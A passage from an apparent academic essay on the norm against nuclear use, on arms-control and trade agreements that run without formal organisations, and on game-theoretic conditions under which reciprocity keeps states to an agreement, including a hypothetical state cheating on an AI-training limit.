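The records from President Eisenhower's administration are stronger evidence of a norm. By 1953 the United States had 1,187 warheads, up from 250 in 1949, so scarcity no longer explained restraint. The National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. Eisenhower said that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down what he called the false distinction between them and other weapons. But Dulles admitted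 on 31 March that they could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion". Both men resented this restriction and were speaking privately to colleagues, so it is hard to see why they would have invented it.

American leaders felt the restriction, but it might not have held. In April 1951 the Truman administration authorised its commander, General Matthew Ridgway, to respond with atomic weapons to a major Chinese air strike from outside Korea. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks collapsed. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concedes that the weapons went unused in Korea partly because China showed restraint. She claims only that the taboo kept American leaders from using them casually and so bought time.

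### Vietnam

The Vietnam War is a better test, because the United States lost it without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He recalled little fear that the Soviet Union or China would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

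Officials feared that an American nuclear strike would bring China into a larger conventional war, and Tannenwald counts this as evidence for the material explanation. But civilian and military leaders disagreed sharply about how great the risk was, so it is unlikely that this fear alone explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons.

In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, described some imaginary weapons to planners at the State Department. In one, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would propel a conventional payload, so that the target suffered only conventional damage. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected them all. Cohen concluded that officials ruled out setting off any nuclear explosive in war, whatever damage it did. Neither military uselessness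 nor horror at mass killing can explain that. The planners may still have had a practical motive, since a small exception could have made the next one easier.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, which contradicted official American policy. At a conference in 1997 he insisted that using them in Vietnam had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable, and that world opinion had nothing to do with it. Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible, and McNamara was speaking three decades later about a war that had damaged his reputation. A memo from 1967 is better evidence. In it, a White House official listed seven ways to speed up the war and marked the last, creating a wasteland with low-yield nuclear weapons, as "virtually unthinkable".

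President Nixon had no such scruples. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few associates planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, code-named Duck Hook, that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests in October. Tannenwald thinks other people's beliefs restrained him, but the evidence is mixed. The protesters opposed the war as a whole, and most of Duck Hook was conventional, so the protests might have stopped the plan even if nobody had treated nuclear weapons as special. Nixon's memoirs support her reading somewhat better. He wrote that he had considered and rejected both using nuclear weapons and bombing dikes because the uproar would have damaged his foreign policy on all fronts.

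### The Gulf War of 1991

When the United States and its allies went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, they had nearly a thousand nuclear weapons aboard ships in the region. Planners looked at some nuclear options, but the political leaders never debated them. President Bush had decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. Asked about small nuclear weapons, his chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that".

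The obvious objection is that the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that it had good conventional alternatives partly because the stigma had led governments to develop them. She may be partly right, but the argument is risky. If a shortage of targets in Korea and a wealth of alternatives in Iraq can both be effects of the taboo, almost no military fact could count against her explanation. She also argues that the desert suited small nuclear weapons well. But Colin Powell, then the senior American general, recalled in his memoirs a staff study that found it would have taken a considerable number of them to seriously damage a single dispersed armoured division.

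The Gulf War therefore provides little evidence about whether the norm could hold under pressure, but better evidence that attitudes had changed. Eisenhower had complained about the taboo in 1953, while officials in 1991 defended it and mostly did not think of breaking it. Even then, they let Iraq believe that a nuclear response was possible, a policy Secretary of State James Baker called calculated ambiguity.

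### What the surveys found

The presidents Tannenwald studied often held back from using nuclear weapons because they expected a public outcry. Researchers can use survey experiments to test whether the public would have objected. They give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the same story, so any differences in the groups' answers, beyond those due to chance, must come from the differences between the stories.

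Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version of the scenario. Fewer than one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally effective, but about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness. Respondents who opposed their use seemed to do so mainly because they feared a precedent that might later encourage nuclear attacks on the United States or its allies.

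The second experiment recreated the choice that Truman faced in 1945. In polls, 80 per cent of Americans supported the atomic bombings straight after the war, but only 46 per cent thought them right in 2015. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino suspected that such polls were misleading evidence of a growing norm against nuclear use, because they did not ask people to weigh the lives of foreign civilians against those of American soldiers.

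*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) describes a July 2015 survey in which a representative sample of the American public read about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. In one version the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and 60 per cent approved of the president using it, according to Sagan in The Harvard Crimson (2017). In another it would kill two million. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reported that almost half of that group preferred the nuclear strike, and that 59 per cent would approve once the president had ordered it. Approval was almost the same even though the bomb would kill twenty times as many civilians. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome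 by the pressures of war".

Revenge may explain part of the result. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* pointed out that the nuclear strike was still nearly the most popular choice even when it was not needed to end the war. The approval figure may also include people who back whatever a president has done in wartime.

### Replications and replies

Later work has mostly confirmed that large numbers of people will support nuclear use in a survey. In a 2022 study, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino put similar choices to people in Britain, France and Israel and found that Americans were not unusually willing to support nuclear use. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020 and found more respect for norms. Fewer people supported the strike if they had first answered questions about the ethics and law of attacking civilians. Opponents of a nuclear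 strike would raise those issues in a real crisis.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected in *The Trump Taboo Test* that invented scenarios remove the real political stakes and context, and they built their experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements during the 2016 campaign. Sagan and Valentino have also changed their method. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes their 2025 study, in which respondents were given competing arguments for and against nuclear use.

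The larger difficulty with surveys of voters is that voters do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of the field, notes that researchers have also used wargames and virtual-reality crises. Reid Pauly (2018) examined declassified records of 26 wargames and found that the American officials and officers playing the decision-makers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Like survey respondents, the players bore no real responsibility, but they were closer to the people who would decide.

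The surveys weaken one part of Tannenwald's account. If leaders held back mainly because they expected the American public to be horrified, they may have been wrong about the public. A restraint based on such a mistake is fragile, because a single popular nuclear strike would reveal the mistake. This criticism applies less to her evidence about allies, neutral countries and officials who personally objected to using nuclear weapons.

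### A moral taboo or a prudent tradition?

A person who holds a moral taboo thinks nuclear use is wrong in itself and barely considers it. One who follows a prudent tradition thinks use would usually be a mistake, because it would set a precedent or ruin the user's reputation. The political scientist T. V. Paul argued for the second view in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). In *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) describe the dispute as significant in the study of public opinion.

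A leader who refrains from using nuclear weapons out of prudence would have no reason to do so if nobody could ever find out, but a leader who observes a taboo still would. Tannenwald herself sees little reason to think that Nixon would have held back if he could have used small nuclear weapons in secret. By this test, Nixon and Eisenhower were at most prudent, while McNamara, by his own account, observed the taboo. The respondents who worried about precedent in 2013 were also prudent.

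The difference would matter most after a first use. People who think nuclear use is wrong can condemn the user and keep their belief, just as murders do not weaken the belief that murder is wrong. But if people were protecting a precedent, they have less left to protect once someone has broken it, especially if the attack succeeded and went unpunished.

A prudent tradition also fits the self-interested states that Stein and Keohane described. Tannenwald acknowledged in a later article that rationalists could explain the taboo as a sensible social convention on weapons against which there is no defence. But the norm still exists even if states follow it out of prudence. Eisenhower and Dulles worried about world opinion because they thought other people really objected. Self-interest can explain why the two men gave way, but not why so many people objected more to atomic bombs than to the firebombing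 of cities.

### How strong is the norm, and what helped it?

The American records are good evidence that a norm against nuclear use exists. Policymakers who hated it complained about it in private and planned around it, and later ones took it for granted. Its strength is much less certain. The norm made nuclear use politically damaging and kept policymakers from considering it in some wars, but no nuclear power has yet had to choose between respecting the norm and being conquered. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from the United States. Tannenwald admits that norms may restrain an open democracy more easily than other states, and that other nuclear states may respect the taboo only because others hold it.

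Non-use is a doubtful regime by Stein's test because governments never jointly decided on it. It comes closer to Krasner's definition because expectations have converged on it. Organisations also helped the norm develop. Tannenwald gives much of the credit to peace movements and to diplomacy at the United Nations, where resolutions and conferences created more places in which a government would have to justify a nuclear attack. In November 2022, after Russian threats over Ukraine, the G20's leaders declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia is a member of the G20, which has no permanent secretariat. Such bodies can state a norm and give governments a place to complain, but they cannot enforce it.

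The norm was probably easier to keep partly because the line is unusually clear, since an explosion is either nuclear or not. Dulles understood this, so he wanted people to think of small atomic weapons as ordinary ones. But a clear line also draws attention away from harm done by permitted means. In 1991 the coalition used no nuclear weapons, but it wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died of the disease and shortages that followed.

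A breach would also be impossible to hide. Nixon bombed Cambodia in secret, but he could not have kept a nuclear strike quiet, so he had to consider the reaction before acting. A norm that depends on disapproval needs this visibility, because others can condemn a breach only if they know about it.

Finally, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and in each of them very few people can order their use. A norm is easier to maintain when it depends on a handful of leaders than when it depends on thousands of companies or army units. This is the least certain of the three conditions, since the number of nuclear states rose from one to nine without any of them breaking the rule. All three conditions were present throughout, so we cannot tell from the history of non-use whether a norm would hold without one of them.

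## How have written agreements fared without an organisation to run them?

Most of what states try to regulate is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. A government can hide a subsidy in its budget, a missile part may look like an aircraft part, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Governments often respond by writing detailed rules, but someone then has to interpret the rules, update them as technology changes and find out who is breaking them. Under the agreements in this table, member governments did these jobs themselves or relied on something much smaller than a formal organisation.

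| Agreement | Main problem | What stood in for an organisation | How breaches came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, 1948–94 | Collaboration | Staff borrowed from a commission for a body that never opened | Exporters ran into the barriers and complained |
| SALT I, 1972 | Collaboration | A two-party commission | Each side's satellites |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Collaboration | Regular meetings; the French foreign ministry circulates papers | National intelligence and other members |
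| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Collaboration | Conferences and, from 2006, a small support unit | Defectors |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Mixed | Host governments, until 2004 | Members' own inspections |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Collaboration | UN discussion groups | Victims' investigations |

Participants can gain by cheating in a collaboration problem, so these agreements are a harder test of whether a regime can do without an organisation than a shared railway gauge is. Parts of them are closer to coordination problems. For example, governments that already want to control missile technology all gain from using the same list.

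### GATT: a treaty with borrowed staff

GATT began as a stopgap but lasted 47 years. In December 1945 fifteen countries started talks on cutting the high tariffs left over from the 1930s. In October 1947 the group, which had grown to 23, signed a deal containing 45,000 tariff concessions that affected about a fifth of world trade. According to the WTO's *The GATT years*, governments were also planning an International Trade Organization, a UN agency alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, with rules on employment and investment as well as trade. The 23 applied their tariff cuts provisionally rather than wait for it. Negotiators agreed the organisation's charter in Havana in March 1948, but the US Congress opposed it, and in 1950 the American government gave up trying to ratify it.

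GATT, the world's main trade agreement, also needed staff. The Havana conference had set up an interim commission for the planned International Trade Organization, and the United Nations (1991) recorded that this commission had provided GATT's secretariat ever since. Governments had abandoned the organisation, but GATT's officials still formally worked for it.

Breaches of GATT's tariff rules were easy to find. An exporter charged too high a duty knew at once and complained to its government, so nobody had to send inspectors. Settling complaints was harder. Panels of experts heard disputes, but members adopted a panel's report by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The University of Warwick describes this mechanism as weak and GATT as little more than a negotiating forum.

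GATT still produced results. Its members held eight rounds of negotiations, with 23 countries in the first and 123 in the last. The Tokyo Round of 1973–79 cut duties in the nine main industrial markets by about a third, to an average of 4.7 per cent on industrial goods. World trade grew by around 8 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and the WTO calls GATT's success in freeing trade "incontestable".

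As GATT's successor, the WTO is not a neutral judge of GATT's record, and trade would have grown anyway as Europe and Japan recovered from the war. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose compared trade between pairs of countries and found little evidence that members of GATT or the WTO traded more than outsiders. Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz replied in 2007 that Rose had counted many colonies and newly independent countries as outsiders although GATT's rules applied to them. After correcting this, they found that GATT had increased trade substantially. The correction is persuasive because an agreement can affect countries that follow its rules without formally joining.

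GATT did worst where protection was hard to measure. By the early 1980s tariffs were low and recessions had pushed up unemployment, so governments in Western Europe and North America turned to farm subsidies and deals that divided up markets. They had already negotiated an exception to the normal rules for textiles. The Tokyo Round produced codes on barriers other than tariffs, but most of these codes had few signatories, mainly industrial countries. In 1994 the members agreed to replace GATT's makeshift arrangements with the WTO. GATT's history is good evidence that a trade regime can manage for decades without a formal organisation, but not that it can do so without staff.

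### SALT I: two rivals check each other

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement, meant to last five years, barred both sides from building more silos for intercontinental missiles and capped the number of missile-carrying submarines each could have. Each side had reason to fear that the other would go on building in secret, and neither was ready to let foreign inspectors into its missile bases.

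The American and Soviet negotiators of SALT I limited things that satellites could see. According to a State Department account, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the agreements followed intensive research into ways of checking compliance without access to the other side's territory. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means", and not to hide weapons from them deliberately. However, the Interim Agreement covered launchers, which satellites can count, but not warheads. Both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while the agreement held.

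The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. The American and Soviet sides each had a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as their government wanted. The commissioners took turns presiding, each side paid its own costs, and the proceedings stayed private unless both sides agreed to publish them. The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, called the commission a "silent service" in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), by which time it had met for fifteen sessions.

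A State Department account in an appendix to the briefing describes the compliance questions the two sides had raised, eight by the United States and six by the Soviet Union. In 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile sites, which would have violated the Interim Agreement if they were for missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were launch control posts. Later intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in 1977.

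In 1976, the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers because it was replacing them with new ones on submarines, but it missed the deadline for 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans raised it. They also accepted an American demand that no more of the new submarines begin sea trials until the work was finished. The Soviet side objected to large shelters that the Americans put over their silos during building work. American officials insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

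Some alarms were false. The press accused the Soviet Union of blinding American satellites, perhaps with lasers, but analysts traced the incidents to fires along Soviet gas pipelines.

This is a good record, but the State Department published it in July 1979, when it wanted the Senate to approve a second treaty, SALT II, and so had a reason to present old disputes as settled. The commission could not supply rules that the negotiators had failed to agree on. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition, but the Soviet delegation did not accept it. When the Soviet Union deployed a larger missile, the SS-19, the United States complained but conceded that this was not a violation. The two sides did not agree on a definition until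 SALT II.

A more serious dispute began in 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials maintained for years that it was for tracking spacecraft, and the commission could not settle the matter. In 1989, when relations were much better, the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty. Detecting the breach had not been enough to make Moscow acknowledge it. An independent agency could have published a finding and perhaps embarrassed the Soviet government sooner, though it could not have dismantled the radar.

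SALT I was fully institutionalised, and it needed no international agency because the United States and the Soviet Union could each check the other's compliance with their own reconnaissance satellites. Most other countries had no such satellites and would have had to rely on assurances of compliance.

### What remains of the US–Russian limits

No treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped long-range weapons, allowed each side to inspect the other's bases, and set up a two-party commission much like the earlier one. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) in *Governing dual-use technologies*, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still keep to the numerical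 limits, but without inspections it was harder for either to confirm that the other was doing so.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

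The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

It is hard to blame the lack of an organisation for the end of New START. The United States and Russia had a working inspection system but lost it because of the war in Ukraine, and then could not agree on what should follow the treaty. A permanent agency would probably have outlived the treaty, as Strange would have expected, but it would have had no limits to check.

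### The Missile Technology Control Regime: members interpret the rules

A country that refuses to sell missile technology loses the sale, and it achieves little if another supplier steps in. The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to deal with this problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the regime's guidelines are strictest for complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments should start from a "strong presumption to deny" such exports and approve them only on "rare occasions". They must never export factories for making them, but they have more discretion over less sensitive items.

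Each government carries out the guidelines through its own law. Members tell one another when they refuse an export licence, which makes it harder for a buyer to place the same order with another member. They meet several times a year and decide by consensus. There are no inspections, so if a member makes a forbidden sale, the others have to learn of it from their own intelligence services, the press or the buyer's missile tests.

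The Congressional Research Service notes that the regime's standards are "widely regarded as effective", but it does not measure their effect, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s and then joined the regime, though American pressure and the country's return to civilian rule may explain this as well as the guidelines do. North Korea never joined, and it sold missiles and missile technology to Iran and Pakistan, which now both have missiles with ranges far beyond 300 kilometres. The guidelines probably slowed some programmes by making parts scarce and expensive, but they could not stop a country that had a willing supplier outside the regime.

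The market for drones has put the guidelines under more strain. China has agreed to follow them but is not a member, and according to press and expert reports it exports the largest class of drones. American manufacturers wanted to compete, and from 2017 the United States proposed looser rules for slower drones. It revised its proposals several times in response to other members but did not get the consensus it needed.

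In July 2020 the United States changed how it applied the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), announcing that it would treat a selected group of large drones, none faster than 800 kilometres an hour, as belonging to the regime's less sensitive category. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) notes that this followed years of lobbying by American arms makers. According to *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (Arms Control Association, 2025), President Biden kept the policy and in January 2025 loosened missile export controls for certain partners. In September 2025 the Trump administration went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

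Nobody has the authority to rule on whether the United States broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which leave each sale to the exporting government's judgement. The US government still describes the regime as an important part of its security policy. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could later justify relaxing them for missiles with conventional warheads. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues instead that the presumption of denial is a Cold War relic and that selling American missiles and drones to chosen countries can be part of the solution.

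Even if the drone rules were out of date, the way they changed exposed a limit of consensus. Any member could block an amendment to the written guidelines, but a powerful member could still change the practice by reinterpreting the existing text.

### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Compliance is difficult to check because medical research uses much of the same equipment and often the same microbes. The convention does not provide for routine inspections. A government that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

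The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, although it was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the official text. It expanded its weapons work behind a supposedly civilian network of institutes called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. When the United States asked about the outbreak, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Wasil and colleagues see the case as a sign that the convention relied too heavily on what states reported about themselves.

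Soviet officials lied about the conduct and never claimed a right to it, which is some evidence of a norm. But the norm affected only what they said, because a government that expects to keep its conduct secret need not fear an outcry.

Inspectors might have missed the programme too. The International Atomic Energy Agency had inspectors when Iran began its secret nuclear work, but an Iranian opposition group exposed that work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The agency then carried out inspections, found Iran in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, whereas no international body had the right to investigate after Sverdlovsk.

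Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared fifty years ago. The CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the treaty talks in Geneva, gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. This is plausible, but the weapons also have serious military drawbacks. They act slowly and unpredictably, and they can infect the side that uses them. Nixon renounced them in 1969, before the convention existed.

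Governments have been trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention since the 1990s, when they began negotiating a binding protocol. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that the protocol would expose American companies' commercial secrets. The 2022 review conference set up a working group to try again, on seven topics that include compliance and verification.

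On 18 August 2026 the group's chair reported that delegates had formally agreed 90.6 per cent of their draft report. The figure makes the talks look closer to success than they are, because delegates can go back on any part until they have agreed on the whole, and the chair had set aside some of the most difficult questions, including the role of consensus in the activities that the report would set up. On verification, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions.

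Even a modest increase in staff depends on the outcome. CBW Events (2026) reported that delegates agreed in February to expand the role of the convention's small support unit but left the number of new posts blank. The working group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. The group works by consensus, so a single government can still block the report.

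### Antarctica and cyberspace

The Antarctic Treaty managed without a secretariat for more than forty years. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959. It bans military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and puts territorial claims on hold. The governments that hosted treaty meetings took turns handling the paperwork, and the main parties could send observers to any station at any time. No war or nuclear test has taken place there. The treaty was easier to keep because the continent offered little worth fighting over and a base on the ice is hard to hide.

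The Antarctic Treaty's secretariat opened in Buenos Aires in 2004. The treaty had been working without one, but a protocol on environmental protection and a growing number of members had made the paperwork a burden. Britain had also finally dropped its objection to an Argentine site. The staff organise meetings and keep records, while the members still carry out the inspections.

The UN's cyber norms have done worse. In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers operate from their territory. The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms that December, the same month that hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged officers of Russian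 military intelligence over the attack, and Russia denied involvement.

A government that can deny carrying out an attack never has to justify it, so other governments do not hear the excuses and pleas for understanding that Kratochwil and Ruggie treated as signs of a working norm. UN members have reaffirmed the eleven norms several times, and in 2025 they agreed to create a permanent forum to discuss them. The forum gives governments a regular place to complain, but no impartial finding on who carried out an attack.

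### How common is informal cooperation?

These agreements are well known and may not be typical. Vabulas and Snidal's data cover a broader set of cases, but only of one kind, informal intergovernmental organisations. The data include the Missile Technology Control Regime but not GATT, SALT I or the Biological Weapons Convention.

The number of formal organisations rose quickly after 1945 and levelled off in the 1990s. Informal ones were rare until the 1980s and have multiplied since. Of the 149 informal organisations that Vabulas and Snidal identified, 94 were still purely informal in 2017, with an average age of 19 years. Another 36 had become more formal: 21 by adding a secretariat, 4 by adopting a treaty and 11 by doing both. The other 19, about half as many, had ended without a replacement. Vabulas and Snidal knew of no formal organisation that had become informal.

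Only 13 per cent of the informal bodies had ceased to exist, compared with 34 per cent of the formal organisations created since 1815. The lower rate is surprising because informal bodies have no staff with jobs to defend, though they are also younger on average and have had less time to fail. They are smaller too, with an average of 24 members against 37 for formal organisations, and Vabulas and Snidal think that a large membership is harder to coordinate without staff.

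States have several reasons to prefer informal arrangements. Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, listed flexibility, speed, control over information, less bureaucracy and the protection of sovereignty, and thought informal bodies especially useful in a crisis. For example, supporters of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, decide case by case whether to take part in an exercise. Governments that control nuclear exports also want secrecy, because publishing some details would help smugglers. And a group without a treaty avoids the kind of ratification fight that defeated the International Trade Organization. In Vabulas and Snidal's account, states still need formal organisations when they want a central staff to run operations or want to strengthen their commitments.

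Biedermann and Stephen, in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, put more weight on power, arguing that strong states see binding commitments as concessions to weaker ones and avoid them when they can. Deadlock in formal organisations also leads states to use informal bodies. After Russia's veto kept the Security Council from acting on the invasion of Ukraine, 57 countries and the European Union used an informal contact group to coordinate support for Ukraine's defence. Biedermann and Stephen cite estimates of more than 200 active informal bodies, up from 149, although some of the increase may come from different ways of counting. Their explanation is compatible with Vabulas and Snidal's but less encouraging. If states choose informal bodies because they are easy to leave, the growing number of these bodies may partly mean that states are less willing to accept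 binding rules.

That growth also does not show that informal bodies change what states do. Vabulas and Snidal argue that the large number of security bodies refutes the view that international institutions handle only secondary matters. The number does show that governments bring serious matters to these meetings, but the dataset records only issues, members and dates, not whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. A group with no staff and almost no budget can last for decades without achieving much. The weapons seizures that Vabulas and Snidal credit to the Proliferation Security Initiative are better evidence than any count of organisations, but judging the initiative's effect would require knowing how many of the shipments the same navies and customs services would have stopped anyway.

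## When does reciprocity keep states to an agreement?

Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union had nobody to appeal to if the other side built too many missile silos, but either could have responded by resuming construction itself. This is an example of reciprocity, in which each party keeps a rule only as long as the others do. Keohane pointed to studies of crises and to game experiments in which combining threats and punishments with promises and rewards produced more cooperation than persuasion and a good example alone.

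A state can answer a breach in kind without a court or police force. But the threat of this deters only a government that cares about its later dealings with the other side and expects the other side to discover a breach in time to respond. Simple algebra shows how much the government must value those later dealings.

### How much must the future count?

The two countries that fish the same sea still score 5 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual cheating, but they now fish every year, with no agreed final year. Each limits its catch until the other cheats, and from then on takes all it can.

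Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to the next round. A point is worth d if it comes next year, d² if it comes the year after, and so on. Write T for the score for cheating alone, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual cheating. A country that always restrains itself gets R every year, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A country that cheats now gets T once and P every year afterwards, or T + dP/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

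R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state that cheats gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later year. If d is 0.5, those losses are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, equal to the one-time gain.

The weight d reflects both patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. A government that values next year's results at 95 per cent of this year's, and sees a 90 per cent chance that the agreement will still matter by then, has a d of about 0.86.

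Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, stated the general rule that a party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. An agreement that rests on this calculation is self-enforcing in Telser's looser sense, though not in Stein's. If both countries knew that this was their last fishing season, both would cheat because they would have no future dealings to lose. By contrast, neither of two railways using the same gauge would gain by changing its gauge alone, even in its last year of business.

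### Secret cheating and lasting leads

So far the victim has noticed the cheating after one round. If cheating stays hidden for L rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them and drops to P only afterwards. The condition for restraint becomes

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left-hand side is the weight a government gives today to the moment of discovery. In the fishing example, that weight must be at least a half. If discovery takes four rounds, d must be at least 0.84, so the government with a d of 0.86 would just about keep its word. If it takes five, d must be at least 0.87, and the same government would cheat.

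The calculation also assumes that retaliation takes away everything the cheat has gained. Sometimes it can't, and the cheat's score after discovery is then higher than 1.

| Cheat's score after discovery | Rounds before discovery | Lowest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 3 or more | Any number | None below 1 |

In the last row, the state that cheats gains from cheating and still ends up at least as well off as if both sides had kept the agreement. Patience does not deter cheating here, because a patient government values a permanent advantage more than an impatient one does.

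Suppose two governments agree not to train AI models beyond a certain level of capability, and one secretly trains a model beyond that level. Each extra month of concealment raises L. If the other government finds out and resumes its own training, the cheat loses its monopoly on the new model but still has the model. If the model also helps its owner build better ones, the cheat may stay ahead permanently. This is the case in the last row of the table, and a threat to resume training would not deter it. The parties would need to detect cheating before it paid off, or have some other punishment that left the cheat worse off than keeping the agreement would.

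The other side might eventually catch up, however, in which case the cheat's lead would work like a longer period of concealment. Four rounds of secrecy followed by four rounds in front, all at 5 points, would raise the threshold to 0.92, which is demanding but not impossible. Unlike overfishing, training incurs its costs first and brings most of its benefit at the end. A government caught halfway through may have spent a great deal for nothing, so the formula greatly understates the value of early discovery. How anyone could discover such training is a separate, technical question.

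Rivalry also makes restraint harder. If each government subtracts half of its rival's score from its own, the scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 5, 1.5 and 0.5. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.78, even if discovery takes only one round.

### Can states count on a next round?

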